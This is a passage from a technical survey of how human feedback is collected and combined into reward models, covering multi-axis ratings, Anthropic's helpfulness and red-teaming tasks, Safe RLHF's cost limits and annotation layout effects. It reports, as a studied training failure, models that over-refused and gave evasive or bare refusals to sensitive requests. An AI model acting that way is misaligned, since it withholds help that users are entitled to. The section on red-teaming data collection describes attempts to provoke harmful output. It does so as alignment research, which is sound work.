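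That is plausible, and separate axes would be a good way to find out which aspects. But their evidence for it is limited. When the same student judged which response was better in both formats, the two answers agreed with a kappa of 0.50, higher than the 0.38 to 0.40 between two students using the same format. Changing the format therefore mattered less than changing the student. After the most disputed cases are removed, agreement between students becomes the higher of the two, but this filtering raises it by design.

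### Joining the scores

A training algorithm that maximises one reward needs one number, so somebody has to decide how much each axis counts. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k$ is the score on axis $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Wang and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65, correctness 0.8 and coherence 0.45, and left out complexity and verbosity. They chose these weights because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. The weights therefore fit that benchmark's idea of a good response, and another developer might want different ones.

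In an invented example, two more responses to the blood-pressure question both score 3 for helpfulness. Response D includes everything the user needs but is badly organised, so it gets 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence. Response E is perfectly clear but leaves out a minor detail, so it gets 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence.

| Rule for joining the scores | D | E | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
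| Helpfulness only | 3 | 3 | None, because the scores tie |
| Plain average of the three axes | 3.00 | 3.33 | E |
| Weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 | 6.05 | 6.15 | E |
| Same weights, but 1.0 for correctness | 6.85 | 6.75 | D |

The chosen response changed even though the annotators' scores stayed the same. With a coherence weight of 0.45, E's two-point lead in coherence adds 0.9 to its total, so D wins only if a point of correctness adds more than that. The choice of rule matters to anyone who converts ratings into pairs for DPO. Wang and colleagues used two rules in one project. They first trained on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone and discarded the ties, which left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,000. They then used their weighted sum to choose the best and worst of ten new responses to each prompt.

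An axis's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Coherence scores vary about half as much as correctness scores, so a typical difference in coherence changes the weighted sum even less than its smaller weight suggests. Correctness has more influence than its weight suggests, because a response rated one point higher for correctness is also rated, on average, 0.94 points higher for helpfulness. The weighted sum therefore rises by about 1.4 instead of 0.8.

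Some rules don't allow one quality to make up for another. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a method called MSRS selects HelpSteer responses with a helpfulness score above 2, a coherence score above 3 and a verbosity score below 2. Response D would fail because of its coherence score, however accurate it was. Correctness has no cut-off, so the rule excludes a coherent, concise but wrong answer only if its helpfulness score is 2 or below.

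#### Learning the weights

A developer can also learn the weights from people's choices. If annotators have scored D and E on every axis and then chosen one, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(\text{E preferred to D}) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k(x)\left[s_k(x,\text{E}) - s_k(x,\text{D})\right]\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded choices. Writing them as $w_k(x)$ lets them depend on the prompt, so correctness could have a weight of 1.0 for medical questions and 0.5 for birthday messages. Response D would then win on the medical question, but a response with E's scores would win if the prompt asked for a birthday message. In an early example mentioned by Hosking and colleagues, Go and colleagues (2023) split an overall preference score into several interpretable features and combined them with a learned function.

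Learned weights reflect whatever the annotators rewarded. If annotators overlook confidently stated errors, a model fitted to their choices will give factual accuracy too little weight, as the regression on overall scores may have done. A developer who sets the weights by hand can give accuracy more weight, but this doesn't help if the accuracy scores are wrong.

Correlation between scores is another difficulty, because when two scores nearly always rise together, the data can't show which one people were rewarding. In an ordinary linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of 0.943 makes the uncertainty in each weight about three times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. The total may still predict choices well, but a developer shouldn't treat the individual weights as a reliable account of what people value. This matters more if the weights vary with the prompt, because there are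 then fewer examples for estimating each one.

### Keeping the scores apart during training

Developers can postpone the decision about weights by training a reward model with one output per axis. If users complain about long answers, the developer can lower the reward for verbosity without paying for new labels. Separate outputs also show which quality is changing. With only a single score, developers could not tell whether a rise came from better answers or from one axis that the language model had learned to exploit.

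SteerLM, a training method that Wang and colleagues use, needs no weights at all. The developer specifies a score for each axis, and the language model learns to write responses that would get those scores. If $a$ is the set of requested scores, the ideal model satisfies

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Conditioning a model on requested scores multiplies the usual probability of each response by the probability that it would get those scores. Suppose a model would normally write a long answer 60% of the time and a short one 40% of the time, and the requested verbosity score is 2. If the long answer has a 10% chance of getting that score and the short one has a 50% chance, the products are 0.06 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their sum raises the short answer's share from 40% to 77%.

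For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues requested scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 for complexity and verbosity. They had requested 4 for everything in their earlier project, but the new training responses were three times as long, and moderate settings worked better. The best SteerLM model scored 8.28 on MT Bench, up from 7.96 before this training. However, they had also used MT Bench to help select which version to report, and the model scored slightly lower than before on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. The control over style is useful, but the evidence that answers improved overall is weak.

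*ORBIT* applies the same idea without retraining the language model. It uses the human ratings from the original HelpSteer to steer the model towards more helpful, more coherent and less verbose text at once. For verbosity, the annotators recorded only how wordy each response was, and the developer decided that less was better. Rating verbosity from bad to good would have built that decision into the labels.

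#### Marking the passage that is wrong

A score for a whole response still doesn't show which words affected it, so the training algorithm has to infer this. With span-level feedback, annotators mark a passage and name the type of error in it. Hosking and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2023), who combined detailed criteria with scores for individual spans in reinforcement learning.

In response A, an annotator could leave the friendly greeting unmarked and mark as misleading the sentence that says feeling well is a good sign. A correctness reward model could then give −1 at the end of that sentence and nothing elsewhere, while another model rewarded the tone. A penalty at the end of the response would also fall on the greeting, and the model being trained would need many other examples to learn that the greeting was harmless.

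An annotator marking spans can highlight a false statement or a repeated phrase, but not an omission, such as response A's failure to mention that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Omissions still need a score for the whole response. Annotators also can't mark errors they don't notice, although having to judge each sentence might encourage them to read more carefully.

### Rubrics and the source of the labels

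A person or an AI model can apply the same rubric, and published results do not always make clear which one did. HelpSteer's ratings come from people and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4. *ORBIT* shows that developers were still using the HelpSteer ratings in 2026. Separate criteria gave poor results in Hong and colleagues' tests, but those tests used AI judges to predict users' votes, so they are weak evidence of how trained annotators would perform with the same rubric.

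AI labels looked competitive on benchmarks in June 2024. ArmoRM, a rating-based reward model trained on labels from GPT-4, scored 90.8 on RewardBench with only 8 billion parameters, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. But GPT-4 had also labelled some of the benchmark's questions. Wang and colleagues later compared their best model trained on human labels with Skywork-Reward, whose training data seems to have included GPT-4 judgements. Their model was within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward on the difficult chat questions that people had labelled, but 11 to 19 points behind on those that GPT-4 had labelled. A benchmark labelled by an AI model can therefore favour reward models trained on that model's judgements.

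Neither source guarantees clean labels. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback scored below 55% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, where random guessing would score 50%. The same model trained on Anthropic's human choices did no better. The researchers blamed noise in both datasets.

Annotators can also explain their judgements in their own words, which avoids fixing the qualities in advance. Wang and colleagues collected written reasons along with the choices in HelpSteer2-Preference. A model trained to write a full justification before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better response. The reasons did not make the model more accurate on this small dataset of about 6,600 comparisons, but they may still help a person check the decision.

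### What the extra answers cost

Detailed labels take longer to collect. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors and £0.30 to rate a pair only for overall quality. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical error check took less than three minutes. In the experiment on tone, crowdworkers had to read a prompt and two responses, answer 14 yes-or-no questions, give two overall scores and look up any doubtful facts in that time. The time pressure probably helps explain why they missed most of the factual errors.

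Fatigue can undo the benefit of asking for more detail. People who hurry through a long form are more likely to score every quality from one general impression, which makes the separate scores redundant. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues reduced the responses per prompt from four to two to limit the mental effort, but they still excluded about half of all annotations.

A reward model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1 on RewardBench, while one trained on HelpSteer2 with the same Llama 3 70B base model scored 88.8. Both datasets rate responses on the same five axes, so the axes can't explain the difference. HelpSteer2 had more annotators per response and stricter checks, which probably helped, but its prompts were also more varied and its responses came from better models. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from having a second or third person rate each response than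 from adding another axis.

The case for using extra axes in the reward is weaker still, since helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench in HelpSteer2-Preference and all five axes together scored 92.4. Wang and colleagues had earlier argued that predicting verbosity separately would stop a reward model from mistaking length for quality. They may be right, but RewardBench scores would reflect this only if enough of the benchmark's pairs matched a long, poor response with a short, good one. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone also gives the developer no way to ask for shorter answers later.

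Diagnosing faults takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. A team could collect overall judgements on all its data and detailed scores on a random sample, giving annotators enough time to check the facts in that sample. If 5% of responses contain a particular fault, 1,000 carefully checked responses would measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would be too small to train a good reward model for that fault, but large enough to show whether the fault had become much more common in the next version of the language model.

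## Judging helpfulness and harm separately

Harm is awkward to score alongside other qualities because, for some requests, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B gave a helpful but harmful answer, advising the user to plan the theft, distract the staff and prepare an escape. After safety training, the model gave a harmless answer that did nothing the user asked for, saying only that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

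An annotator who has to say which answer is better must weigh harm against help, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did so. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators choose a refusal over a plan. The Bradley–Terry model would put the refusal's score only 0.4 points above the plan's, as if the two answers were nearly equal. Yet all 100 annotators might agree that the plan is both more useful and more harmful, and disagree only about whether the harm outweighs the help.

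### Anthropic's two tasks

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated judgements of helpfulness and harm by giving Anthropic's crowdworkers two tasks. In both, a crowdworker chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with any task involving text and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

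The interface used the eight-step scale that Lambert describes. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, using only which response won. In the red-teaming data, they treated the more harmful response as the rejected one. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness tends to score the theft plan above the refusal, and one trained only on avoiding harm tends to score cautious answers above useful ones. Training a single reward model on both kinds of comparison worked well, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the red-teaming data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model but only 1.5% for their largest.

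One suggestion is that the reward model may first identify which kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. This works when someone asks for a cake recipe or for help robbing a bank, but a question about picking locks resembles both kinds of conversation, and the data contain little to show which standard should apply.

#### How the data rewarded evasive answers

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they traced the problem to the red-teaming task.

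A reply such as "I can't answer that" is less harmful than almost any answer that assists with a crime, so it gets a high score. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to get that score, which is easier than learning to be useful. The data also contained few examples of anything better than a bare refusal, because crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful response. Their conversations got steadily worse, and after the first turn the model was rarely shown a thoughtful reply to a harmful request.

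Dropping weak preferences may have added to the problem. If one response refuses curtly and the other explains why the request is dangerous, neither is clearly more harmful, so a crowdworker would probably mark the weakest preference. That comparison would then disappear from the training data, although it could have taught the model how to refuse well.

Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining the harm in a request and trying to talk the user out of it. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also advised others to have crowdworkers choose the better response, so that conversations improve. But in early trials of that design, some crowdworkers made mistakes because they were trying to provoke harmful responses while picking the least harmful one. A developer could avoid this confusion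 by having one person write the attack and another judge the responses.

### Safety labels and specific rules

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, they chose one response in each pair and also recorded whether the responses were safe. The pairs fell into three categories:

| Category | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|
| The chosen response is safe and the other is not | 18% |
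| Both responses are safe | 47% |
| Both responses are unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. This removed some obvious mistakes, but it may also have removed cases where an annotator thought a useful answer was worth a small risk.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. The helpfulness score had no influence on tagged prompts, so a model could learn to give informative refusals to them only if annotators had rewarded such refusals in the safety task.

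DeepMind asked narrower questions when it trained Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. In one task, participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. In another, participants chose the best of several responses. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used both in reinforcement learning. Participants who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

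Raters can more easily judge whether a chatbot broke a specific rule, such as not claiming to be human, than whether its answer was harmful. A broken rule also shows the developer what to fix. But a list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought of.

### Classifying harm, then ranking twice

Ji and colleagues at Peking University had annotators judge the same responses for both helpfulness and harm. Most of the responses were Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts that other researchers had written to provoke harmful behaviour. The annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

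In the second stage, annotators saw several answers to one prompt, along with their safety labels, and ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. An annotator who thought a label was wrong could flag it for the researchers to check.

The instructions defined helpfulness without regard to harm, so a clear, accurate recipe for methamphetamine would count as helpful. Anthropic separated the two less strictly, because its instructions for the helpfulness task said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

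On the full dataset of about 334,000 labelled answers, annotators agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels, 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe", so chance would produce roughly 51% agreement on them, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. If chance agreement on the comparisons was 50%, their kappas are 0.25 and 0.22. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was safe, but poorly on which of two answers was more harmful.

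A later dataset from the same group, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), kept the separate rankings, expanded the classification to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. The severity levels are useful because, as Ji and colleagues had noticed, an answer flagged in several categories is not necessarily worse than an answer flagged in one.

#### Does separation improve agreement?

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared separate rankings of helpfulness and harm with a single ranking. They had crowdworkers give one overall preference for each pair of responses from their first round of data collection.

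| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers | Kappa, if chance agreement was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which is safer? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Which is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

Researchers also inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Both results fit the idea that the overall question made crowdworkers decide for themselves how to trade off helpfulness against harm.

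Separate rankings may not reliably improve agreement, though. In Ji and colleagues' larger dataset, agreement on the separate rankings was about the same as Dai and colleagues found for a single ranking. The prompts and the mix of answers may have differed, so the direct comparison is better evidence, but it comes from one batch of responses by one small model.

### Less harmful is not the same as acceptable

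Suppose one answer to the question about stealing explains how to distract the staff, and another also explains how to remove security tags. The first answer is less harmful, but neither is acceptable. A comparison would still add the first to the training data as the good example. In Meta's safety data, this could have happened with the 35% of pairs where both responses were unsafe.

A safety label alone has the opposite weakness. In 82% of Meta's pairs, the two responses had the same label, so the label couldn't show which was safer. Dai and colleagues combined both kinds of information in a cost model, a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If response 1 is more harmful than response 2, the loss is

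$$L = -\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(s_1C_1) - \log\sigma(s_2C_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

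The two answers about stealing are both labelled harmful, and costs of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.49. Subtracting 4 from each cost leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total loss to 4.49, because both answers now count as safe, contrary to their labels. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone leave undetermined.

This model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, but only about 85% in the next two. By then the language model had stopped giving the most obviously harmful answers, so the remaining cases were presumably closer to the boundary.

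### Setting a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues trained one model for helpfulness, which outputs a reward $R$, and the cost model for harm. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, their goal was

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and the language model's responses. Training should make answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Dai and colleagues also included a constant that lets the developer demand a lower average.

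To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which sets the current price of harm. The language model trains to maximise $R - \lambda C$, and $\lambda$ changes as training proceeds. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the method to models that also process images. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\bar{C}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ controls the speed of the change. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average cost of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.22, which makes harmful answers less rewarding. An average cost of −1 lowers it to 0.90, so helpfulness counts for relatively more.

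#### Comparison with a fixed weighted sum

A developer could instead subtract the cost with a fixed weight. In the following invented example, the weight is 1.

| Answer to the question about stealing | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Cost at or below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed theft plan | 9 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Refusal that suggests a food bank | 3 | −2 | 5 | Yes |
| Bare refusal | 0 | −2 | 2 | Yes |

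The theft plan has the highest weighted sum because its helpfulness outweighs its harm. Limiting each answer's harm score to at most zero rules the plan out. The refusal that suggests a food bank then wins because it is the more helpful of the two acceptable answers.

Any weight above 1.2 would also make that refusal win. But if the plan were thorough enough to have a reward of 19, the weight would have to exceed 3.2, which can worsen answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a user asks how to clean with bleach. A full answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of −1, while an evasive one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. If the weight exceeds 2.5, the evasive answer wins, even though the full answer was already safe. No fixed weight would handle both prompts correctly.

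The multiplier only partly solves this problem, because at any moment it is still a single weight for every prompt. But it stops rising when the average cost reaches the limit, so training has less reason to make safe answers even more cautious. The limit is also weaker than the one in the table. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. If one answer in ten has a cost of 9 and the other nine have a cost of −1, the average is zero, which meets the limit.

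#### What the training achieved

Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B three times, collecting new attacks and new judgements between rounds. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. People's ratings also imply that they would prefer the final model's response to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

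"Safe RLHF" compared seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier. A well-chosen fixed weight might come closer than this comparison suggests, because the paper tested nothing between 1 and 2 and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Even so, the multiplier saves developers a long search for a good weight.

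Ji and colleagues compared several ways of training Alpaca-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's.

| Feedback and training | Wins for helpfulness | Wins for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings and safety labels, with the multiplier | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Cost from the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Cost from the average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.4% | 59.1% |
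| One combined ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The two classifier methods resemble Sparrow's rule model. Averaging did worst on harmlessness, partly because it dilutes a serious violation. If the classifier is certain that an answer falls into one of the 14 harm categories and no others, the average score is only 1/14, or about 0.07. Classifier scores also change little when a very harmful answer becomes slightly less harmful, whereas a ranking records that improvement.

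The gap between separate and combined rankings is large, but the version with separate rankings also used safety labels and a different training method, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from asking two questions instead of one. Models trained on Anthropic's data often declined to answer or gave too little detail, which fits Bai and colleagues' account of how that data rewarded evasion.

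Later work has tried to strengthen the limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Dai and colleagues' method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit, and proposes a version that should do so with high probability. A later method from that paper's lead author constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm as the model generates text, so a developer could adjust the trade-off without retraining.

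All of these methods depend on the cost model. If it gives a dangerous answer a cost below zero, the answer passes, and the helpfulness model may reward it highly. That risk is greater when annotators have learned to rank a good methamphetamine recipe above a vague one.

### Multiplying the two scores

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, combines the scores differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Earlier safety training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This works poorly when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses, so the newer method judges the response's content instead.

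AI graders, rather than human annotators, give each response a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is $h \times s$, which discourages both harmful and evasive responses. A refusal can earn a good helpfulness score if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. In an invented example, a response that provides a theft plan scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. Two refusals both score 1 for safety, but a bare one might score 0.1 for helpfulness and one that suggests a food bank 0.6, so their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6.

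The method still lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe refusal. OpenAI reported that the method made GPT-5 more helpful and safer, particularly on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Those results support judging the response instead of only the request, but they don't show how well human annotators would answer the same two questions.

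#### Checking minimum requirements first

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe SearchLLM, a model they built to answer search queries on RedNote, a Chinese content platform. Human annotators first score each answer separately on minimum requirements, such as whether the evidence supports it, and then compare the answers side by side. An answer can therefore win the comparison and still be recorded as failing a requirement.

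The annotators' judgements calibrate a set of automated checks and AI judges, which score answers during training. Wu and colleagues combine the scores as

$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the scores for the minimum requirements, from 0 to 1, and $U$ is a weighted average of other qualities, such as usefulness and brevity. They call this a gate, because a low $B$ is supposed to cancel out a high $U$.

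Despite its name, the gate does not strictly enforce the paper's nine minimum requirements. If an answer completely fails one and passes the other eight, $B$ is 0.60. With a perfect $U$, that answer would get a reward of 0.60 and score higher than an answer that passed every check but had a $U$ of 0.55. A developer who wants a strict minimum would have to reject the failed answer or set its reward to zero.

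The gate nevertheless did better than a weighted sum on six of seven groups of qualities. The exception was basic answer quality, which is itself a minimum requirement. These scores came from the same reward system that trained the models, but human experts also preferred the gated model's answers in a separate test on 1,000 queries. In an A/B test, users of the complete system were 2.8% less likely to search again than users of the previous one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

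Wu and colleagues name safety as a minimum requirement, but their nine listed checks cover factual support, basic quality and format, and none is specifically for dangerous content. Their results are therefore better evidence for checking requirements before comparing answers than for treating safety as one of those requirements. They also didn't test whether annotators would judge differently if they compared the answers first.

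### Objections to separate judgements

Asking about harm separately doesn't give annotators the facts they need to judge it. Information about a medicine's lethal dose may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone who is suicidal, and annotators may not be able to tell from the text who is asking. OpenAI's labellers had the same difficulty when they judged potential harm for InstructGPT. Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each answer looks harmless, but Dai and colleagues' method covered only single exchanges.

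Ji and colleagues partly address this by judging the question and answer together. When a user asked how to "get rid of" homeless people, an answer about affordable housing and support services made the exchange harmless despite the hostile question. Specific categories also reduce guesswork, but they can't supply missing information about the user. A developer therefore still needs a policy for cases in which the same answer would help most people and endanger a few.

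Annotators also disagree about what is harmful, and the way an interface presents responses may change their ratings. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. A different group might disagree with them about what counts as harmful in a category such as controversial topics and politics. High agreement within one group wouldn't show that users in other countries would accept its judgements.

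Separate questions about helpfulness and harm at least reveal when annotators disagree about safety. If four out of ten annotators label an answer unsafe, the developer can ask a specialist or set a stricter limit for that topic. With a single ranking, the developer might assume those four simply found the answer unhelpful. The developer loses this information if it keeps only the majority label.

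A more basic objection is that separation moves the trade-off between helpfulness and harm from annotators to the developer, who chooses the categories, the limit on harm scores and the formula that combines the scores. Users have no say in these choices, but they have no say in a single ranking either, where the trade-off comes from the guidelines and whichever annotators the company hired. A numerical limit is easier to inspect and can be changed without new labels, so separation seems better if the company is open about its choices.

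Two separate rankings don't show whether annotators think an answer's help is worth its risk, which an overall choice would record. For a question about picking a lock, they may show only that the detailed answer is both more helpful and more harmful. Whitfill and Slocum raised the same problem about choices in general. *PKU-SafeRLHF* therefore includes some overall preferences alongside the separate rankings. A developer could collect overall judgements on a sample of difficult requests and use them to check the limit. If most annotators prefer the detailed answer about locks but the trained model refuses to give it, the limit is probably too strict.

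## How layout, order and assistance change the answers

Annotators can answer the same question about helpfulness or harm differently depending on how the form presents it. Survey researchers have documented such effects for decades. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from that literature in which people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. These effects are larger for opinions than for facts, and much of what annotators judge is closer to opinion.

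### Left, right and side by side

Suppose an annotator has a slight habit of choosing the response on the left. If $b$ is the strength of the habit, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(\text{left chosen}) = \sigma(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + b)$$

With $b = 0.4$, the annotator chooses the left-hand response in 60% of comparisons between equally good responses. A response that is better by 1 point would win 73% of the time without this bias, but it wins 80% of the time on the left and 65% on the right. If the software assigns sides at random, the average is 72%, so randomisation almost removes the effect of a moderate bias.

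A reward model that scores each response separately doesn't receive the response's position as an input, so it can't learn to prefer responses on the left. But labellers' preference for the left can still distort its scores if position correlates with something in the text. For example, if a team always puts its new model's responses on the right, the reward model learns to give lower scores to phrasing typical of the new model.

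Randomising the sides doesn't show which annotators habitually choose one side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped and counting how often the annotator chooses the same response both times. Someone who always clicks left would never choose the same response twice, and someone who guesses would do so about half the time. An attentive annotator might also score close to half if the responses are nearly equal in quality, so the check works best on pairs where one response is clearly better.

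Showing two responses together also affects what people notice. In 2004, the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang used the term distinction bias for the tendency to exaggerate differences between options seen side by side. An annotator might choose a response for its tidier headings, even though a user who saw only the other response would not miss them. This bias may have contributed to the disagreement between formats that Bansal and colleagues found.

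### One screen or several

Kern and colleagues ran a cleaner test of layout by assigning people to forms at random. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could contain both, and everyone read the same definitions. Each of the five forms collected three sets of labels per tweet.

| Form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
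|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators were least likely to apply both labels when the two appeared on the same screen. On that form they could continue after selecting one label, while the other forms required a separate answer for each. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people stopped after the first label that fitted, and that others exaggerated the difference between the categories because they saw them together. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the hate speech button always came first. If annotators stop early, they will under-report faults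 on a page with a long list of fault flags, like the one for InstructGPT.

In the two forms that went through the whole batch twice, annotators applied each label less often when it came second. Fatigue would explain this, though Kern and colleagues didn't test for it. Reversing the order within each tweet made less difference: 1.4 percentage points for hate speech and 0.3 for offensive language. They report the hate speech difference as highly significant, with a test statistic of 5.93. A simple calculation that treats every label as independent gives about 2.1, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a larger effect, with annotators labelling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

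Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each form and tested every version on labels from all five forms combined. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 77.2% for the one-screen form to 80.2%. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Predictions of which tweets were offensive largely agreed across the models trained on the four multi-screen forms, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90. The one-screen model's predictions agreed less with theirs, with an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75.

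The form therefore affected the trained model as well as the labels. However, models did no better on test labels from their own form than on labels from the others, which does not fit well with the idea that models learned a different concept of offensiveness from each form. It seems more likely that the form changed how readily people said yes. That would still matter for a cost model that takes its zero point from harm labels. In this experiment, the layout alone raised the share of positive labels from 51.6% to 58.8%, a shift of about 0.3 in log-odds.

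### Letting annotators look things up

Annotators also need to know enough to judge a response. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reward model improves when annotators get help with this. The same annotators checked three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions.

For the first batch, the labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw an AI model's notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the judgement was, what a user would want, and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants. They had to search the web when a task involved checking facts, and get an AI model to run any code. They could consult AI models about the answer but couldn't leave the decision to them.

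| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| Added pairs, checked without help | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Added pairs, checked with notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Added pairs, checked with the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

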